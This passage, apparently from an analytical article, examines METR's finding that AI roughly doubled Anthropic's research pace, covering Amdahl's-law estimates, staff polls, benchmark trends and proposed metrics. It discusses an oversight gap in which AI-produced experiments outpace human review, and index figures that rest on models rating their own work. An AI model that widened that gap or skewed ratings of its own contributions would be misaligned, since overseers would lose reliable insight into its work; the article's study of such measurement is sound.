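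The central figure is close to the 1.77 that Kwa calculated from Anthropic's code output in July. The agreement is encouraging because the two estimates use different data, but the uncertainty is so wide that the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

Some forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt has since called himself seriously wrong. She adds that the AI 2027 scenario placed a doubling of the pace in early 2027, so Anthropic may be a few months ahead of it.

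### What METR found about bottlenecks

METR considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would prevent further progress in capabilities over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, but warned that it may have missed something important. Thezvi notes that Anthropic deleted the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version.

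METR was looking for anything that would prevent further progress, so its finding does not rule out a bottleneck that slows research without stopping it. If half of the original work still went at its old speed, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of two, however good AI became at the rest. Anthropic could then keep improving its models at twice the old pace for another year without running out of chips, data or ideas.

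The four limits in METR's statement also leave out several steps that people still carry out, such as choosing research directions, judging ambiguous results and approving large training runs. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far, although there are signs that these will soon matter more. As McCandlish understands it, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The published findings do not show how much the remaining human work slows progress.

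Most data centres that a company orders today will not open within the 12-month period, so METR's findings do not rule out a hardware shortage that appears after 18 months.

METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. The pace has probably doubled anyway, so a very low ceiling on the speed-up, such as 1.5 times, now looks unlikely at Anthropic. The data cannot distinguish a ceiling of three times from one of 30.

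### The August risk report

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review covers an August report in which Anthropic assessed the models it had on 15 July. METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is reached when AI doubles the speed of progress.

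In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

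The estimates vary too widely for any available method to tell 1.97 from 2. But the difference matters in practice, because Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to protect its models from theft and to monitor its AI development by the time it crosses the threshold. A company that sets such a threshold has to decide in advance what to do when its estimate is close to the threshold but could be far too high or too low.

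When METR's documents appeared, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has since addressed its standing under the policy in a filing for its stock-market listing. According to Rodriguez, the company states there that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. She adds that Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications but has not said what it will do.

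### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

In October, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If their work really went 12 times as fast and overall progress doubled, Amdahl's law gives the share of the work that AI accelerated:

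2 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/12), so p = 6/11, or about 55%

This would leave 45% of the work at its old speed. The accelerated share is 25% if progress is really 1.3 times as fast, and 73% if it is three times as fast.

The next table shows the effect of smaller productivity gains, with the share still at 55%. The last column uses Kwa's formula for progress, which raises researchers' productivity to the power 0.55 to account for the role of computing power.

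| Gain in employees' productivity | Progress under Amdahl's law | Progress under Kwa's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 6 times | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 12 times | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | no ceiling |

Under Amdahl's law, raising the productivity gain from six-fold to 12-fold speeds up progress by only 9%, because most of the remaining time already goes to other steps. Under Kwa's formula, a 12-fold gain would make progress almost four times as fast, which is more than METR considers likely. That formula gives a doubling only if the true productivity gain is about 3.5-fold. The gap between an estimated 12-fold productivity gain and a doubling of progress may therefore come from bottlenecks, exaggerated estimates or both.

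The employees' answers may well be exaggerated. They voted with emoji in informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service. According to Infobae, METR regards these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company.

People can also badly misjudge their own speed. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show that today's tools slow anyone down, but it does make a self-reported figure from a quick poll hard to trust.

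METR (2026) had raised similar concerns about an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and criticised its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

A clearer question might produce better answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would be true if Anthropic considered AI as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including when thinking, writing and in meetings. Its author thought a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. By the same definition, a 12-fold gain would be as useful as finishing a month of meetings, planning and coding in two or three days.

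Employees may also have counted "Cadillac tasks", meaning tasks they would never have done by hand. Partly to avoid this problem, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in the spring how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time they saved.

The figures of 12 and two also cover different periods. Employees were describing their work in October, while the index reflects a year of models and the research that went into them. An improvement in October's research may not appear in a finished model for months, so if the employees were partly right, the pace could still increase without better tools. For these reasons, the 55% illustrates how a large task speed-up can shrink, but it doesn't measure how Anthropic's work divides.

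### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervised this work. The figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a model that misjudges the importance of its own work could distort them.

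If Claude did 26% of the original work instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of about 1.35 times, which is not enough to double the pace. Most of a doubling would have to come from work that people lead with AI's help, which agrees with what employees told METR. The 26% could contribute even less if it includes experiments that nobody would have run without AI.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the two published values gives similar dates, reaching about 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. But companies usually automate the easiest work first, and two values six months apart cannot show whether the index will rise more slowly once the remaining work has no clear score, as with choosing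 research directions.

Code output rose earlier than overall progress. According to Anthropic, code per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026 as models began to work on their own for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, code output had risen eightfold, but the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

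AI generates half of the new code at Google, according to company figures cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Such shares are poor measures of how much AI speeds up research, because AI could write half of the code either by doubling the total or by replacing half of what people used to write. In both cases, the share doesn't measure how many useful experiments followed.

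### Evidence from other companies and public benchmarks

Records of ordinary work most directly challenge the idea of rapid acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that new data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks inside these companies than benchmarks suggest, because real work is messier. He compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI with two forecasts, the AI 2027 scenario and an extrapolation of METR's time horizons. From June to October, that length grew far more slowly than in either forecast.

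Naam's evidence is closer to daily research work than a benchmark is. However, he tests forecasts of how long AI can work alone, whereas METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models improve when people and AI work together. An AI that needs frequent help can still double the pace of improvement if it lets each researcher try many more ideas. The two findings conflict only if progress depends mainly on AI doing long tasks alone, and at Anthropic it apparently doesn't yet.

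The speed-up may also differ between companies. Naam writes that he uses little data from Anthropic because it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Nobody has yet made the same measurement at two laboratories, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has really accelerated more than its rivals.

Benchmarks allow a broader comparison, and they show that progress had accelerated once before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: Epoch's own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. To see which worked best, it fitted each curve to only the earlier results and checked how well the curve predicted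 scores over the next six months.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used separate straight lines for older models and for reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before answering. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, scores jumped and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

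This earlier acceleration began before AI agents did much research. It coincided with more reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer. A doubling in the pace of progress does not by itself show that AI has started to improve AI, because a new training method can have the same effect. METR's claim about the cause therefore depends on its other evidence, much of which is private. The change of method could also explain part of Anthropic's catching up, if the company benefited from it later than its rivals.

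The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and laboratories have not focused on training models for these conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. Still, the pattern suggests that progress has accelerated most on tasks that laboratories can score automatically and have chosen to train on. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for much the same reason.

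Outsiders who follow only released models may also miss a recent acceleration. thezvi notes that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and an unchanged trend afterwards, but the unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. The delay before release could lead people to underestimate progress most when it is fastest. If a laboratory releases its models three months after employees begin to use them, the public is about seven points behind when the laboratory gains 29 points a year, but under four points behind when it gains 15.

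The tests are becoming less useful for the most capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), based on METR's evaluations of public models, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. An index that combines benchmarks has the same problem, because its estimate of the pace of progress depends increasingly on the few tasks that the best models still fail.

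### Which measurements would reveal the bottlenecks?

In March 2026, several months before METR's assessment, Chan, Padarath and their co-authors proposed a set of metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They argued that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and provide little information about how companies choose ideas or how automation affects the pace of progress and human oversight. They recommended using several metrics together because none is reliable alone.

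Some of their metrics could help to locate a bottleneck, as the next table shows.

| Metric | What a change could indicate |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Review, waiting or decisions take over the hours that coding used to need |
| How a company divides its computing power | AI agents and training leave less for experiments |
| Capital's share of research spending | Spending moves from staff to computers as AI takes over work |
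| Randomised trials with and without AI | AI speeds up real tasks, whatever employees believe |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | People have stopped making choices that used to hold up the work |
| Later checks on how well oversight worked | A faster process has let more errors through |

Chan and colleagues say a company can fairly easily track its headcount, how it divides its computing power, and capital's share of its spending. Recording how researchers spend their time takes more effort, and randomised trials take much more. They suggest that outside organisations could help by building time-tracking software and designing better surveys.

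Records of how researchers spend their time would address the main gap in METR's published evidence. Suppose two laboratories make progress twice as fast as before. In the first, researchers spend most of their day directing AI agents, and in the second, they spend most of it reviewing results and waiting for experiments. Their index scores could be the same, but only the first could expect to benefit much from a better coding agent. The second would gain more from extra chips or a reliable way to check results.

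The metrics would also show whether a company has removed a bottleneck by weakening oversight. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the amount of oversight that research needs and the amount it receives. Faster research widens this gap if AI produces more code and experiments while the number of people checking them stays the same. A company that stopped reviewing half of its experiments might record faster progress for a while, so a count of the errors that reached later stages would make its pace easier to interpret.

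METR received data on several of these subjects from Anthropic, including headcount, training compute and staff surveys, but little of it reached the public. Chan and colleagues expected companies to object to publishing sensitive figures. They suggest that some metrics could go only to auditors or government officials, and that governments could set up confidential reporting and publish industry-wide totals. Such totals could show whether laboratories are devoting more of their computing power to AI agents, without disclosing what any one company has learned. Checking whether an acceleration at one laboratory was real would still require someone with access to its records.
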